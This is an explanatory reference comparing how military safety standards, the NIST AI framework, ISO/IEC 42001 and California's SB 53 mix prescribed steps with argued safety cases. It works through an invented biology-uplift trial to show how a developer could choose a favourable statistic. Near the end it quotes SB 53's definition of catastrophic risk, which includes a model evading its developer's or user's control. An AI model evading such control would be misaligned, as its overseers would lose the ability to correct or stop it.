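# Prescribed steps and safety arguments in four AI governance instruments

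## Fixed requirements and argued safety cases

Authorities that regulate or buy hazardous technology can list the steps a manufacturer must take, such as which hazards to analyse, which tests to run and whose signature to obtain. Or they can leave the steps to the manufacturer and require a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a given system is safe enough for a given use in a given setting. Britain formally introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965 (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026). Industries such as energy and transport had traditionally relied on compliance with design rules. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) attributes the move away from that approach to accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, after which critics objected that rules gave firms little reason to examine the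 safety of their own systems as a whole.

Companies that build the most capable AI models now face both fixed requirements and demands for safety arguments, many of them from four instruments. These are the AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST); ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages its AI work; SB 53, California's transparency law for frontier AI; and the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, whose signatories send the EU AI Office a Model Report on each of their most capable models. Each instrument mixes prescribed steps with required reasoning, but you have to read the clauses to see how much of each it contains. Two military standards, one American and one British, make the two elements easier to recognise.

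### Defined tasks and a risk matrix: MIL-STD-882E

The US Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), better known as MIL-STD-882E, governs how military programmes and their contractors handle hazards in anything from vehicles to software. It sets out a process with eight elements: document the approach, identify hazards, assess the risk, identify measures against it, reduce it, verify the reduction, accept the remaining risk, and manage risk for the rest of the system's life. It also includes 25 optional tasks, which bind a contractor only when the contract calls for them by number. In Task 208, a functional hazard analysis, the contractor breaks the system down into its major components, works out what happens when a function fails or acts at the wrong moment, and classifies the consequences by severity.

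The risk assessment runs through a table. For each hazard the programme picks a severity category and a probability level, and the table returns a risk level:

| Probability | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
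| Improbable | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

"Catastrophic" covers any death and any loss of $10 million or more. "Improbable" generally means a probability of less than one in a million. A hazard that could kill is therefore rated at least Medium, even if it is improbable, unless the designers remove it. Training, warnings and protective equipment do not count as removing it. The top severity category has no upper limit, so a mishap that would kill one person is in the same category as one that would kill a hundred thousand.

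Following these steps still requires judgement. Somebody has to decide whether a mishap is "unlikely, but possible", often without data on how frequently it happens. A programme may use its own matrix if it obtains formal approval, and a contractor may propose dropping a task if it gives its reasons. Above all, the appropriate authority must accept the risk from a known hazard before anyone exposes people, equipment or the environment to it, and for Serious and High risks a representative of the users must formally concur beforehand. The table only classifies the risks, because the standard defines acceptable risk as the risk that this authority is willing to accept without further mitigation.

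The scheme is hard to apply to software because historical data cannot supply the failure probability of a single software function. For software, it therefore uses prescribed tasks instead of probabilities. The programme rates how much control the software has over hazardous hardware on a five-level scale, then combines that rating with severity to get an index. At index 1, the programme must analyse the requirements, architecture, design and code, and run in-depth safety tests, while at index 4 safety tests are enough. If a programme skips the index 1 work, its manager must either find the resources for it or seek formal acceptance of a High risk.

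That is a sensible approach when nobody can measure what matters, but it leaves a gap, because the mandatory sections don't require anyone to argue that the listed tasks are enough for the particular software. The nearest thing to such an argument is Task 301, the safety assessment report, which gathers the matrix, the test results and a summary of each risk, and adds a statement on the system's readiness to test, operate or proceed. The task specifies the report's contents in some detail, but not how they must support the statement.

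### A compelling argument: Defence Standard 00-056

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2023), Defence Standard 00-056, requires the contractor to produce a "compelling, comprehensible and valid case" that the system is safe for a given application in a given environment. Hamilton, in *A New Concept in Defence Safety Standards*, describes how the issue released in January 2005 moved away from mandated processes and made suppliers justify their systems by explicit arguments. The ministry's guidance, ASEMS's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), distinguishes the case, which brings together all of a project's safety information, from the report that summarises its arguments, which matters when a reviewer receives only the report.

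The contractor may choose its own methods of analysis but must justify them in the safety case as adequate and suitable. It must offer diverse evidence, so that an error in one test does not invalidate the whole argument, and its engineering work must be able to detect evidence that could refute a safety claim. Where the evidence falls short, the safety case report must give a rationale for operating the system anyway and ways to mitigate the remaining risk.

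Many fixed requirements remain. The contractor must keep a hazard log, write a safety management plan, appoint an auditor independent of the work under audit, and choose mitigations in a set order that begins with eliminating the hazard. The 2023 issue changed every "should" in the requirements to "shall" to avoid commercial ambiguity.

Even after the contractor has made its argument, only an accountable person nominated by the ministry can judge that a risk is tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable. "As low as reasonably practicable" is a test from British safety practice that requires reducing a risk until the cost of going further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The ministry may also appoint an independent safety auditor, whose remit includes checking whether the contractor's outputs are correct, valid and fit for purpose.

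Both standards prescribe steps and lead to an official's decision, but they differ in what must come between the steps and the decision. A contractor under MIL-STD-882E supplies ratings and results, which the matrix converts into a risk level, while a contractor under 00-056 must explain why the results, taken together, are good grounds for believing that the system is safe.

### The parts of a safety case

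*Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) lays out a common way to take that explanation apart. Claims assert that something has a property, such as being safe. Evidence establishes facts. Arguments are the bridging rules that lead from the facts, or from smaller claims, to the claim in question. Defeaters are doubts and objections, facts that would undo a claim if they turned out to be true. To these Buhl and colleagues add the scope or context, the conditions under which the argument holds. An invented case for a train's brakes shows how the parts fit:

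```
CONTEXT     passenger service on one line, up to 120 km/h,
            brakes serviced every month

CLAIM       the train can stop before any red signal on the line
   ^
ARGUMENT    in the worst weather on this line, the stopping distance
            is shorter than the distance at which the driver
            can see the signal
   ^
EVIDENCE    200 brake tests on wet and dry track;
            a survey of sightlines at every signal

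DEFEATER    the tests used new brake pads, and trains in service
            run on worn ones
            (breaks the step from EVIDENCE to ARGUMENT)
```

Without a middle layer of argument, a reader must guess how the test results support the claim. Feakins, Habli and Morgan find this fault in a published sketch of an AI safety case, which attaches evidence directly to the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattack.

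Defeaters are the part of a safety case that a company has least reason to write down, since the people who build a case want it to succeed. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) treats this as ordinary confirmation bias and proposes making the search for defeaters a documented part of the case, which may include a "countercase", a full argument that the top claim is false. According to *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), a team that finds a defeater can try to refute it, here by testing worn pads and finding that the train still stops in time. If the defeater stands, the team has to change the argument or the system, perhaps by lowering the speed limit or replacing the pads sooner. *Defeater Cards* (2026) adds that a team should record its reasons for dismissing a defeater, because reviewers will want to audit them. Critics reply that even a careful document of this kind can give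 false assurance.

### Four kinds of duty

Both military standards combine several kinds of obligation, so "prescriptive" and "argument-based" describe single clauses better than whole documents. The four names in the table are this reference's own and do not appear in the instruments. The sample clauses are also invented. The "weights" in the first are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them has the model.

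| Duty | Invented clause | A company breaches it when |
|---|---|---|
| Task duty | "The developer shall encrypt the model's weights in storage." | it stores the weights unencrypted |
| Disclosure duty | "The developer shall publish the results of its biological-risk tests." | it withholds or misstates the results |
| Justification duty | "The developer shall explain why its biological-risk tests are adequate." | it lists the tests and gives no reasons |
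| Acceptance duty | "The developer shall not release the model until it has concluded, with reasons, that the remaining risk is acceptable." | it releases the model without such a conclusion |

A company that reports a test on 500 novices has disclosed the test, but to justify it, the company must also explain why novices, rather than trained biologists, were the right people to test, and why 500 were enough. A justification duty is weaker than an acceptance duty, because a company can have good reasons for its choice of test and then learn from that test that its model is dangerous.

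MIL-STD-882E consists mainly of task duties. It has a firm requirement for acceptance before anyone is exposed to the hazard, but it requires very little justification. Defence Standard 00-056 includes many justification duties as well as tasks, and leaves acceptance to someone other than the contractor. A rule can therefore require either an argument or sign-off without requiring the other.

Written reasons also constrain a company only if someone can reject them. So besides asking what duties each instrument imposes, we need to ask who may reject the company's reasoning and with what effect. Under MIL-STD-882E, the acceptance authority can refuse to accept a risk, and people then may not be exposed to the hazard. Under 00-056, the accountable person can find a risk intolerable, and it must then be reduced whatever the cost. The safety auditor has less power, because the contractor has to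 fix only the non-conformities that the parties agree on. In both countries, the party that can refuse is also the customer, which gives its refusal a commercial force that few regulators have.

AI companies mostly sell to the public and have no single customer of that sort. In *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, a post from the UK's AI Security Institute, Buhl, Hilton and colleagues outline a process with two checks. A red team tries to break the argument and can send the case back to its writer, as can the person who makes the decision. They expected safety cases to be most useful, for the time being, in companies' internal decisions. If a company runs the whole process itself, both checks are internal, and management decides what effect a rejection has.

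### A model release with fixed numbers

To illustrate the differences, suppose a company with annual revenue above $500 million has trained a model with 2×10^26 computing operations and wants to put it on the market. The model's training compute exceeds the thresholds at which California's law treats a model as a frontier model (10^26 operations) and the EU AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk (10^25). The company has a framework, a standing document on how it assesses and limits severe risks from its models. The framework contains risk tiers, which are measurable levels of capability or risk at which the company promises stronger safeguards.

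The company tests whether the model helps untrained people do dangerous biology by giving a biology task to two separate groups of 250 novices. In the group with the model, 75 people (30%) succeed, compared with 50 (20%) in the group without it. The ratio of the success rates is 0.30 / 0.20 = 1.5, which is below the ratio of 2 where the company's risk tier begins.

Another 500 novices would not have produced exactly the same numbers, so the ratio needs an interval around it. The standard method works on the natural logarithm of the ratio, because the logarithm varies from trial to trial in a roughly symmetrical way:

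```
ln(1.5)             =  0.405

standard error      =  sqrt(1/75 - 1/250 + 1/50 - 1/250)
                    =  sqrt(0.02533)
                    =  0.159

95% interval (log)  =  0.405 ± 1.96 × 0.159
                    =  0.094 to 0.717

95% interval        =  exp(0.094) to exp(0.717)
                    =  about 1.10 to 2.05
```

The model almost certainly helps, since the whole interval lies above 1. Whether it helps enough to reach the tier is less clear, because the best estimate, 1.5, is well below 2 and the upper end of the interval is just above 2.

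The company could publish the two success rates and their ratio, note that 1.5 is less than 2, and release the model. Every figure would be correct, and publishing them would satisfy a disclosure duty. A full safety case would also have to address the range between 1.5 and 2.05.

The case would first need to explain which number the company compares with the tier, because the model is below the tier by the point estimate but in it by the upper end of the interval. The calculation above leaves 2.5% of the uncertainty on each side. A company that worries only about underestimating the danger could instead quote a one-sided 95% limit, which comes to exp(0.405 + 1.645 × 0.159), or 1.95. That limit uses the same data and is also labelled "95%", but it puts the model below the tier. A reviewer would want to know which limit the company picked, why, and whether it chose before seeing the results.

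A larger trial would reduce this difficulty. With 300 novices in each group and the same success rates, the upper end of the two-sided interval falls to 1.99. But more participants reduce only the error due to chance, and the more serious defeaters have other sources. The novices may have used the model clumsily, and a determined user might get far more out of it. People with some laboratory training may gain more than novices do. The company may have tested a version that refused some questions, and users may find ways around the refusals. The trial may also overstate the risk, because its task may be much easier than the real undertaking it stands for. The safety case would have to address each of these possibilities with evidence, and either refute it or let it change the conclusion.

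The estimate can also become less accurate over time. A safety margin is the allowance a company makes for error and change when it compares a model with its risk tiers. In Buhl and colleagues' illustrative case, the margin covers a year of expected gains from better prompting and from scaffolding (software around a model that helps it carry out longer tasks), as well as some additional training. Once the model improves by more than the margin allows, the developer has to write a new case. If the company in the example expected such gains to raise the ratio by a third, the ratio would go from 1.5 to 2.0, and the point estimate itself would reach the tier.

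The threshold is a doubling of the success rate on a laboratory task. In the view of Buhl and colleagues, a company that shows it has followed its framework has not yet made a safety case, because the case must also justify the framework and explain why a model below the threshold is safe enough to release. Here, that would mean explaining why danger should begin at a doubling. A rise from 1% to 2% is a doubling, and so is a rise from 20% to 40%, though the second produces twenty times as many additional successes. Buhl and colleagues' sketch defines unacceptable risk as a chance of one in ten million or more per year of causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths. To connect the laboratory result to a figure like that, the case would have to account for how many people would try, the other steps they would have to master, and the chance that somebody would stop them. Otherwise, it would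 have to make a more modest claim.

The military standards are of limited help here because MIL-STD-882E defines a mishap by unintentional harm and 00-056 defines an accident by unintended harm, whereas the concern is a user who intends harm. The form of the safety argument still applies, and perhaps its timing does too. Feakins, Habli and Morgan object that AI developers tend to write safety cases about a finished model and treat it as safe because tests at release found nothing alarming. They point out that aircraft are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout development, not because the test flights ended without a crash. By that standard, the company should have begun its safety case before training, with decisions such as how to alter the training to limit the model's dangerous biological knowledge, and should continue it after release until it withdraws the model.

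The company's safety case is unlikely to be conclusive. In the AI Security Institute's post, Buhl and colleagues wrote that full and correct safety cases for frontier AI were not yet possible. The open problems they listed included how to quantify confidence in an argument and how far evaluations generalise. The company can rely less on its trial by treating the model as if the ratio were already 2 and applying the safeguards that its framework prescribes for that tier. Its case then has to show that the safeguards work, rather than that the model is too weak to matter.

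## How the NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001 manage risk

The NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001 each give an organisation a way to manage risk and let it decide how much risk to accept. Both are voluntary and apply to any AI system, from a hiring tool to a frontier model. NIST does not check whether anyone follows its framework, but an organisation can pay an outside auditor to certify that it meets the ISO standard.

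### The four functions of the NIST framework

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) is a guide for organisations that design, develop, deploy or use AI. Congress called for it in a 2020 law, and NIST consulted companies and the public through three workshops and two drafts. Its Core divides risk management into four functions. Each function is divided into categories, which state broad outcomes, and then subcategories, which state narrower ones.

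| Function | Subject | Categories | Subcategories |
|---|---|---|---|
| GOVERN | policies, roles, training and culture across the organisation | 6 | 19 |
| MAP | a system's purpose, setting and possible impacts | 5 | 18 |
| MEASURE | tests, metrics and monitoring | 4 | 22 |
| MANAGE | decisions about the system and responses to its risks | 4 | 13 |

Under MAP, a company with a medical chatbot would describe who will use it and what harm bad advice could do. Under MEASURE, it would test how often the advice is wrong. Under MANAGE, it would decide whether to release the chatbot and plan what to do if a patient is harmed. Under GOVERN, it would set up the staff, rules and lines of responsibility for the other three functions.

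A subcategory in the NIST framework describes a situation that ought to exist, usually without naming who must bring it about, whereas the military standards state what a contractor "shall" do. According to NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), the actions are not a checklist, and users may carry out the functions in any order and select only some of the subcategories. A companion Playbook suggests practical steps, which are also optional. The framework therefore contains no duties in the strict sense, but you can still sort its sentences by what they would require of a company that chose to follow them.

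If the NIST framework were mandatory, most of its subcategories would require tasks or internal records. A few come close to requiring justification. Under MEASURE 1.1, a company documents the risks that it will not or cannot measure. Under MEASURE 1.2, it regularly assesses whether its metrics are appropriate. Under MEASURE 2.5, it documents the limits on how far its findings generalise beyond the conditions in which it developed the technology. A company that followed all three in earnest would write down much of the material for a safety case, but it would not have to assemble that material into an argument.

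### An acceptance claim without a threshold

Three NIST subcategories together come close to an acceptance duty. Under MAP 1.5, the organisation determines and documents its risk tolerances. Under MEASURE 2.6, the system "is demonstrated to be safe", and "its residual negative risk does not exceed the risk tolerance". Under MANAGE 1.1, someone determines whether the system achieves its purposes and whether development or deployment should proceed.

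The framework does not specify what form the demonstration must take, though a strict reader could take "demonstrated" to require something like the compelling case in Defence Standard 00-056. MEASURE 2.6 adds that safety metrics should reflect reliability, robustness, real-time monitoring and response times when the system fails. A company could present these measurements without explaining why they together show that the system is safe.

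The framework also contains no threshold. NIST states that it "does not prescribe risk tolerance", which it defines as an organisation's readiness to bear a risk in order to achieve its objectives. That definition suits a risk that falls on the organisation, but in the biology example the company would gain from the release while the public would bear most of the risk. MIL-STD-882E also leaves the acceptable level of risk to someone's willingness to accept it, but the customer decides rather than the manufacturer.

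NIST expects organisations to follow any limits that law, their industry or their profession has already set, and to define a "reasonable" tolerance where none exist. It also concedes that a risk management framework may not be readily applicable in some contexts until the difficulties of specifying a tolerance are resolved. Severe misuse of frontier models looks like one of these contexts, and no US law sets a numerical limit for it.

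The NIST framework comes closest to setting a fixed limit on risk in the one passage that does not depend on the company's own tolerance. It states that where a system presents unacceptable risks, for instance because "catastrophic risks are present", development and deployment should cease in a safe manner until the organisation can manage them sufficiently. However, this passage appears in the introductory discussion of how to set priorities, not among the 72 subcategories, and the organisation itself judges whether the risks are unacceptable.

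Under GOVERN 2.3, executive leadership takes responsibility for decisions about risk. Under MEASURE 1.3, independent assessors or internal experts who were not front-line developers of the system take part in regular assessments. Neither subcategory gives anyone the power to reject the conclusion of the safety demonstration described in MEASURE 2.6. A decision either to proceed or not to proceed satisfies MANAGE 1.1, and since users may select among subcategories, a company could adopt MANAGE 1.1 without adopting MEASURE 2.6.

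NIST left these gaps partly because it was writing for organisations of every size and sector, and no single limit would suit both a hospital's scheduling software and a model that can help with virology. It also pointed to the lack of agreement on robust ways to measure AI risk. A limit, and a person to enforce it, must therefore come from somewhere else, such as a more specific NIST document, a customer or a statute.

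### The profiles and the revision

Profiles adapt the NIST framework to particular settings. An organisation can write its own by describing how it manages AI risk now and how it wants to manage it, then planning how to close the gap. NIST also publishes profiles for technologies and sectors.

In July 2024 NIST released a profile for generative AI, NIST AI 600-1. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page describes it as a way to help identify the technology's unique risks and choose actions to address them. The profile covers twelve risks, including access to information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and attaches about 200 suggested actions to the subcategories of the Core. Several apply directly to the biology example. Before developing a highly capable model, a company should plan periodic tests of whether the model could assist with such weapons. It should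 also set minimum thresholds, review them when it approves a deployment, and have a plan to halt a system that poses unacceptable risk. The profile does not specify what the thresholds should be, so a company whose tier began at a ratio of 10 would have followed the suggestion as fully as one whose tier began at 2.

NIST is at an early stage of developing a profile for critical infrastructure, such as power grids and water systems. *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026), a two-page concept note published in April, proposes guidance for operators of such infrastructure. The note is more demanding in tone than the Core, referring to deterministic behaviour, fail-safe operation, rigorous testing and, for some systems, verifiable performance guarantees. It also proposes to help operators communicate their requirements to developers and suppliers. An operator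 that can decline to buy a system has some of the power that a defence ministry has over its contractors, so it could be a strict reader of a developer's demonstration. So far NIST has published aims and requests for input but no requirements. NIST's topic page on AI, now titled *Super intelligence* (2017), still listed the note after an update on 30 September 2026.

NIST is also revising the framework itself. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told the agency to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. NIST's website describes the revision as in progress, and no new version appears to have come out by December 2026, so version 1.0 remains current. The deletions would affect passages such as GOVERN 3, which covers the diversity of the teams that make decisions about risk, but would not require changes to MAP 1.5, MEASURE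 2.6 or MANAGE 1.1. NIST could still change more than the White House asked for.

In a separate draft, NIST has proposed a four-stage method for building evaluations that suit an organisation's own objectives. It took comments on the draft until 6 October, according to *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026), a notice from the US standards institute ANSI. Better tests would strengthen the evidence under MEASURE 2.6, but a company would still have to explain what result is good enough.

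### Statutes that give the framework legal weight

A voluntary framework can acquire legal force if a statute rewards or requires its use. Colorado went furthest in this direction with its 2024 AI Act, which it has since repealed and replaced. The act required businesses that used AI for consequential decisions about consumers to take reasonable care. According to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026), they could demonstrate that care by maintaining a risk management programme consistent with the NIST framework. Fryc's *Incentives or Obligations?*, an analysis for the Future of Privacy Forum, adds that the act required such a programme, accepted ISO/IEC 42001 as an alternative model for it, and gave companies that complied with a recognised framework an affirmative defence, which the company itself had to prove.

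On 14 May 2026, Colorado's governor signed a law that repeals and replaces the act. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) reports that the new law takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by the AI company xAI delays it. The new law focuses on transparency and consumer rights. It drops both the affirmative defences and the duty to maintain a risk management programme, according to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*.

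Texas has kept its reference to NIST. Under the Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 149*, which took effect on 1 January 2026, a court may not find a company liable for a violation it discovered through its own internal review if it "substantially complies" with the latest version of the generative AI profile or another recognised risk management framework. This defence is narrower than Fryc's description of it as one for companies that comply with a framework, because compliance does not help a company that learns of its violation from the attorney general. Companies that discover a violation through adversarial testing or feedback from someone else have a defence without following any framework.

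Because the provision refers to the latest version of the profile, NIST can change the conditions of a Texas legal defence whenever it revises the document. The meaning of substantial compliance is also unclear when the document consists of suggestions. A court would have to decide how many of the 200 actions are enough, or whether a company may rely on its own selection if it chose carefully. The answer will rarely matter for a release like the one in the example, because the Texas prohibitions depend largely on intent, such as intent to discriminate or to encourage crime. A company that releases a general-purpose model with a poorly understood biological risk does not obviously violate any of them.

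Other states refer to outside standards more loosely. Montana's SB 212 requires those who deploy AI in critical infrastructure to have a risk management framework that considers these standards. California and New York require frontier developers to describe how they use such standards.

The framework may also matter in court even without a statute. Fryc argues that courts already use documents of this kind to decide what reasonable care means, and that following them is becoming a baseline for reasonable conduct. The general principle is well established, but the negligence decisions Fryc cites involve a school district and a cruise line, so its application to an AI developer is still a prediction. Fryc also notes cases in which compliance did not protect a manufacturer from punitive damages, in one of them because the manufacturer knew of a remaining risk and neither warned of it nor fixed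 it. That case might count against a developer with an interval that crosses its own risk tier.

### What ISO/IEC 42001 requires

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system. A management system is the set of policies, roles, procedures and reviews an organisation uses to control its work, as distinct from the product it makes. Like Defence Standard 00-056, the ISO standard uses "shall", and an organisation that wants a certificate must meet all the main clauses.

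The organisation first sets risk criteria, which must allow it to distinguish acceptable risks from unacceptable ones. It then defines a risk assessment process, which must identify risks, analyse their consequences for the organisation, individuals and societies, estimate their likelihood where applicable, and compare the results with the criteria. Repeated assessments must be able to produce "consistent, valid and comparable results".

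In a separate impact assessment, the organisation has to determine how a system's deployment, intended use and foreseeable misuse could affect individuals, groups and societies. It must document the results and take them into account in the risk assessment. The company in the example would record the risk from dangerous biology here, since misuse by a novice is foreseeable. The standard allows the organisation to share the results with interested parties but does not require it to publish them.

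In the next step, risk treatment, the organisation chooses how to deal with each risk, determines the controls it needs, and writes a treatment plan. Controls are measures of any kind that affect a risk, such as a test procedure, a restriction on access or a rule about training data. Designated managers must approve the plan and accept the remaining risks. This sign-off requirement falls short of the acceptance duty defined earlier because the managers need not give reasons. The clause also requires them to approve only the plan, not the release of a particular model.

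The remaining steps are meant to keep the system working. The organisation repeats its assessments at planned intervals and when significant changes occur. It must select objective and impartial internal auditors to check whether its practice matches the standard and its own rules. Top management then reviews the whole system, including the audit results, and decides on improvements. When somebody finds a nonconformity, meaning a failure to meet a requirement, the organisation must correct it and consider whether to remove its cause.

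### Annex A and the Statement of Applicability

Annex A of ISO/IEC 42001 lists 38 controls under nine objectives, which cover topics such as AI policy, data quality, information for users and relations with suppliers. Most of the controls are broad. Under control A.6.2.4, the organisation defines and documents how it will verify and validate its AI systems, and specifies criteria for using those measures. Under A.6.2.5, it documents a deployment plan and makes sure that the appropriate requirements are met before deployment. The guidance in Annex B mentions test methods, the choice of test data and release criteria, but the organisation decides the content of all three.

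An organisation does not have to adopt every control. It works out what it needs to treat its risks, compares the result with Annex A to make sure that it has not overlooked anything necessary, and adds controls of its own where the annex falls short. It records the outcome in a Statement of Applicability, which lists the necessary controls and justifies each inclusion and exclusion. Two invented entries for the company in the example might read as follows:

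| Control | Included? | Justification |
|---|---|---|
| A.6.2.4, verification and validation | Yes | The risk assessment found that the model could help untrained people do dangerous biology. |
| A.10.3, suppliers | No | The company builds the system itself and buys no data, models or AI services for it. |

The statement is the clearest requirement in either document to justify decisions. To write it, an organisation must consider controls it might have preferred to ignore, and an auditor can check its reasons for excluding a control against the facts. For example, if the company in the table had bought part of its training data, its reason for excluding the control on suppliers would no longer hold.

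But the reasons concern whether the organisation needs a control. The first entry explains why the company tests its model for biological risk, but not why a trial with 500 novices is a good test or why a ratio of 1.5 is reassuring. A company could fully justify all 38 entries without discussing either point in the statement.

### How a certification audit works

ISO writes standards but does not certify anyone. Certification bodies do that, and national accreditation bodies check that the certifiers are competent and impartial. ISO/IEC 17021-1 sets the general rules for certification audits of all kinds of management systems.

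If the company in the example wants a certificate, it hires a certification body and proposes a scope, such as the whole company or a single product line. In stage 1, the auditors review the documents, including the Statement of Applicability, and judge whether the company is ready for the main audit. In stage 2, they check whether the company does what its documents describe. They interview staff, inspect records and follow a sample of activities through the management system. For example, they might trace one model from its impact assessment to the managers' acceptance of the remaining risk.

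The auditors classify each nonconformity as major or minor. A major one casts doubt on whether the system can achieve its intended results, for example because the company has never carried out an internal audit. The company must correct it, and the certifier must verify the correction before issuing a certificate. For a minor one, an acceptable plan for correction is enough. People who did not take part in the audit then decide whether to certify the company.

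A certificate lasts three years. The certifier checks part of the system in a surveillance audit at least once a calendar year. The first of these audits takes place within twelve months of the certification decision. Before the certificate expires, the certifier audits the whole system again for recertification. The certifier can suspend or withdraw the certificate if the company stops meeting the requirements.

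These rules are not specific to any technology, and an auditor who knows how to inspect a factory's quality system may not understand a model evaluation. ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, therefore adds requirements for bodies that certify AI management systems, including what auditors must know about AI and how long the audit should take. The standard should make it harder for a certifier to sell a quick audit by generalists. The audit still does not evaluate the model, and the auditors do not have to repeat any of the company's tests.

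An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is evidence that the organisation had a working system for managing AI risk, within the stated scope and in the samples the auditors examined. This has some value for safety, because a company with assigned responsibilities, regular internal audits and a procedure for correcting failures is less likely to lose track of a known hazard. But two companies with very different appetites for risk can both hold a certificate, because each meets criteria it set for itself. Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, a certified organisation may not put the certification mark on a product or use it in any way that suggests the product itself conforms.

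Several large AI developers have been certified to ISO/IEC 42001. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained an accredited certificate from the audit firm Schellman. Two months earlier, Amazon Web Services had announced an accredited certificate for four of its services, including Bedrock, through which customers use models from Amazon and other developers. Google and Microsoft have obtained certificates for some of their cloud and assistant products. A certificate for a cloud service covers how the provider manages that service, but it may cover little of how a laboratory trains a new model and decides whether it is too dangerous to release.

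### Why Europe drafted a separate standard

The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to have a quality management system. ISO/IEC 42001 might seem to meet that need already, and it was available before the act became law. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC nevertheless drafted a new standard for the purpose, prEN 18286, and put it out for public enquiry in October 2025. (The letters "pr" mark a draft.)

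ISO/IEC 42001 and the EU AI Act define risk differently. In ISO/IEC 42001, risk is the effect of uncertainty, and an organisation assesses it in relation to objectives that it has largely chosen itself. The act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, and aims to protect health, safety and fundamental rights. An organisation can therefore run an excellent management system for its own objectives and still sell an AI system that breaks the law.

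The act's list of contents is also more specific. A provider needs a strategy for regulatory compliance and procedures for monitoring its systems after sale and reporting serious incidents to the authorities. These duties apply to particular products, while an ISO certificate covers an organisation.

If a provider follows a European standard that the Commission has cited in the EU's Official Journal, the authorities presume that the provider meets the requirements the standard covers. They make no such presumption based on an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. None of this applies directly to the company in the example, because the requirement concerns high-risk systems, and general-purpose models come under other parts of the act.

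### The example release under both processes

The trial in the example gave a ratio of 1.5, with an interval that reaches just past the start of the company's risk tier at 2. If the company followed both documents, its files might contain these entries:

| Clause | What the company records | What it can leave unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| NIST MAP 1.5 | The company tolerates a ratio below 2. | why danger begins at a doubling |
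| NIST MEASURE 2.5 | The trial used novices and one version of the model. | whether experts or better prompts would change the conclusion |
| NIST MEASURE 2.6 | The ratio is 1.5 (1.10 to 2.05), which is within tolerance. | why 1.5, and not 2.05, is the number to compare |
| NIST MANAGE 1.1 | Deployment should proceed. | how the decision follows from the evidence |
| ISO risk criteria | A ratio below 2 is acceptable. | why danger begins at a doubling |
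| ISO Statement of Applicability | The company needs a test for biological risk. | whether this test is a good one |
| ISO risk treatment | A designated manager accepted the remaining risk. | the manager's reasons |

The file would probably include the interval, because NIST recommends that test methods come with measures of uncertainty. A conscientious team might also explain its choice of number under MEASURE 1.2 or 2.13, which deal with the quality of metrics and test methods. If "demonstrated" is read strictly, the company has not satisfied MEASURE 2.6 until it has dealt with the part of the interval above 2. But a company that reads the word more loosely can complete all 72 subcategories without doing so, and nobody is responsible for correcting it.

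ISO/IEC 42001 puts more pressure on the company. If the company compared the point estimate with the tier for this model and the upper end of the interval for the next one, its assessments would hardly be consistent or comparable. An auditor could reasonably expect a written rule about which number to use, and one who knew some statistics might also ask whether a method that ignores the interval gives valid results. The standard therefore gives the company a reason to fix its rule in advance, which would prevent it from picking whichever number looks best after the trial.

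The rule can still be lenient. Suppose the company's procedure prescribes the upper end of the interval, but the team used the point estimate and approved the release. If the auditors sample this trial, they will record a nonconformity, because the upper end, 2.05, is above the tier. The company could respond by strengthening the model's safeguards or running a larger trial. It could also amend the procedure to prescribe the point estimate, have management approve the change, and apply the new rule to every model from then on. Its records would then be consistent, and the auditors might well accept the correction, although the evidence about the model would not have changed.

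## What California's frontier AI law requires

Under ISO/IEC 42001, an organisation can write its own criteria, and an auditor checks that it keeps to them. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, similarly requires a large developer to publish a framework of its own design, and the state can seek a penalty if the developer departs from it. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the act on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) is an unofficial copy of the full text. The main duties are in sections 22757.10 to 22757.16 of the Business and Professions Code.

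### Who and what the law covers

A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a foundation model using more than 10^26 computing operations. This total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which can push a model over the threshold. A frontier developer is large if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Most of the law's requirements apply to large frontier developers, including the company in the example.

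The law deals only with catastrophic risk. This is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things:

- giving expert-level help with the creation or release of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
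- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The second item does not cover a hack in which a criminal directs a model step by step, because a human is supervising the attack. The law also excludes risk from information that a model gives out if the public can find much the same information in a source other than a foundation model. The company in the example would have to decide whether help that raises novices' success rate from 20% to 30% is "expert-level", a term the law does not define.

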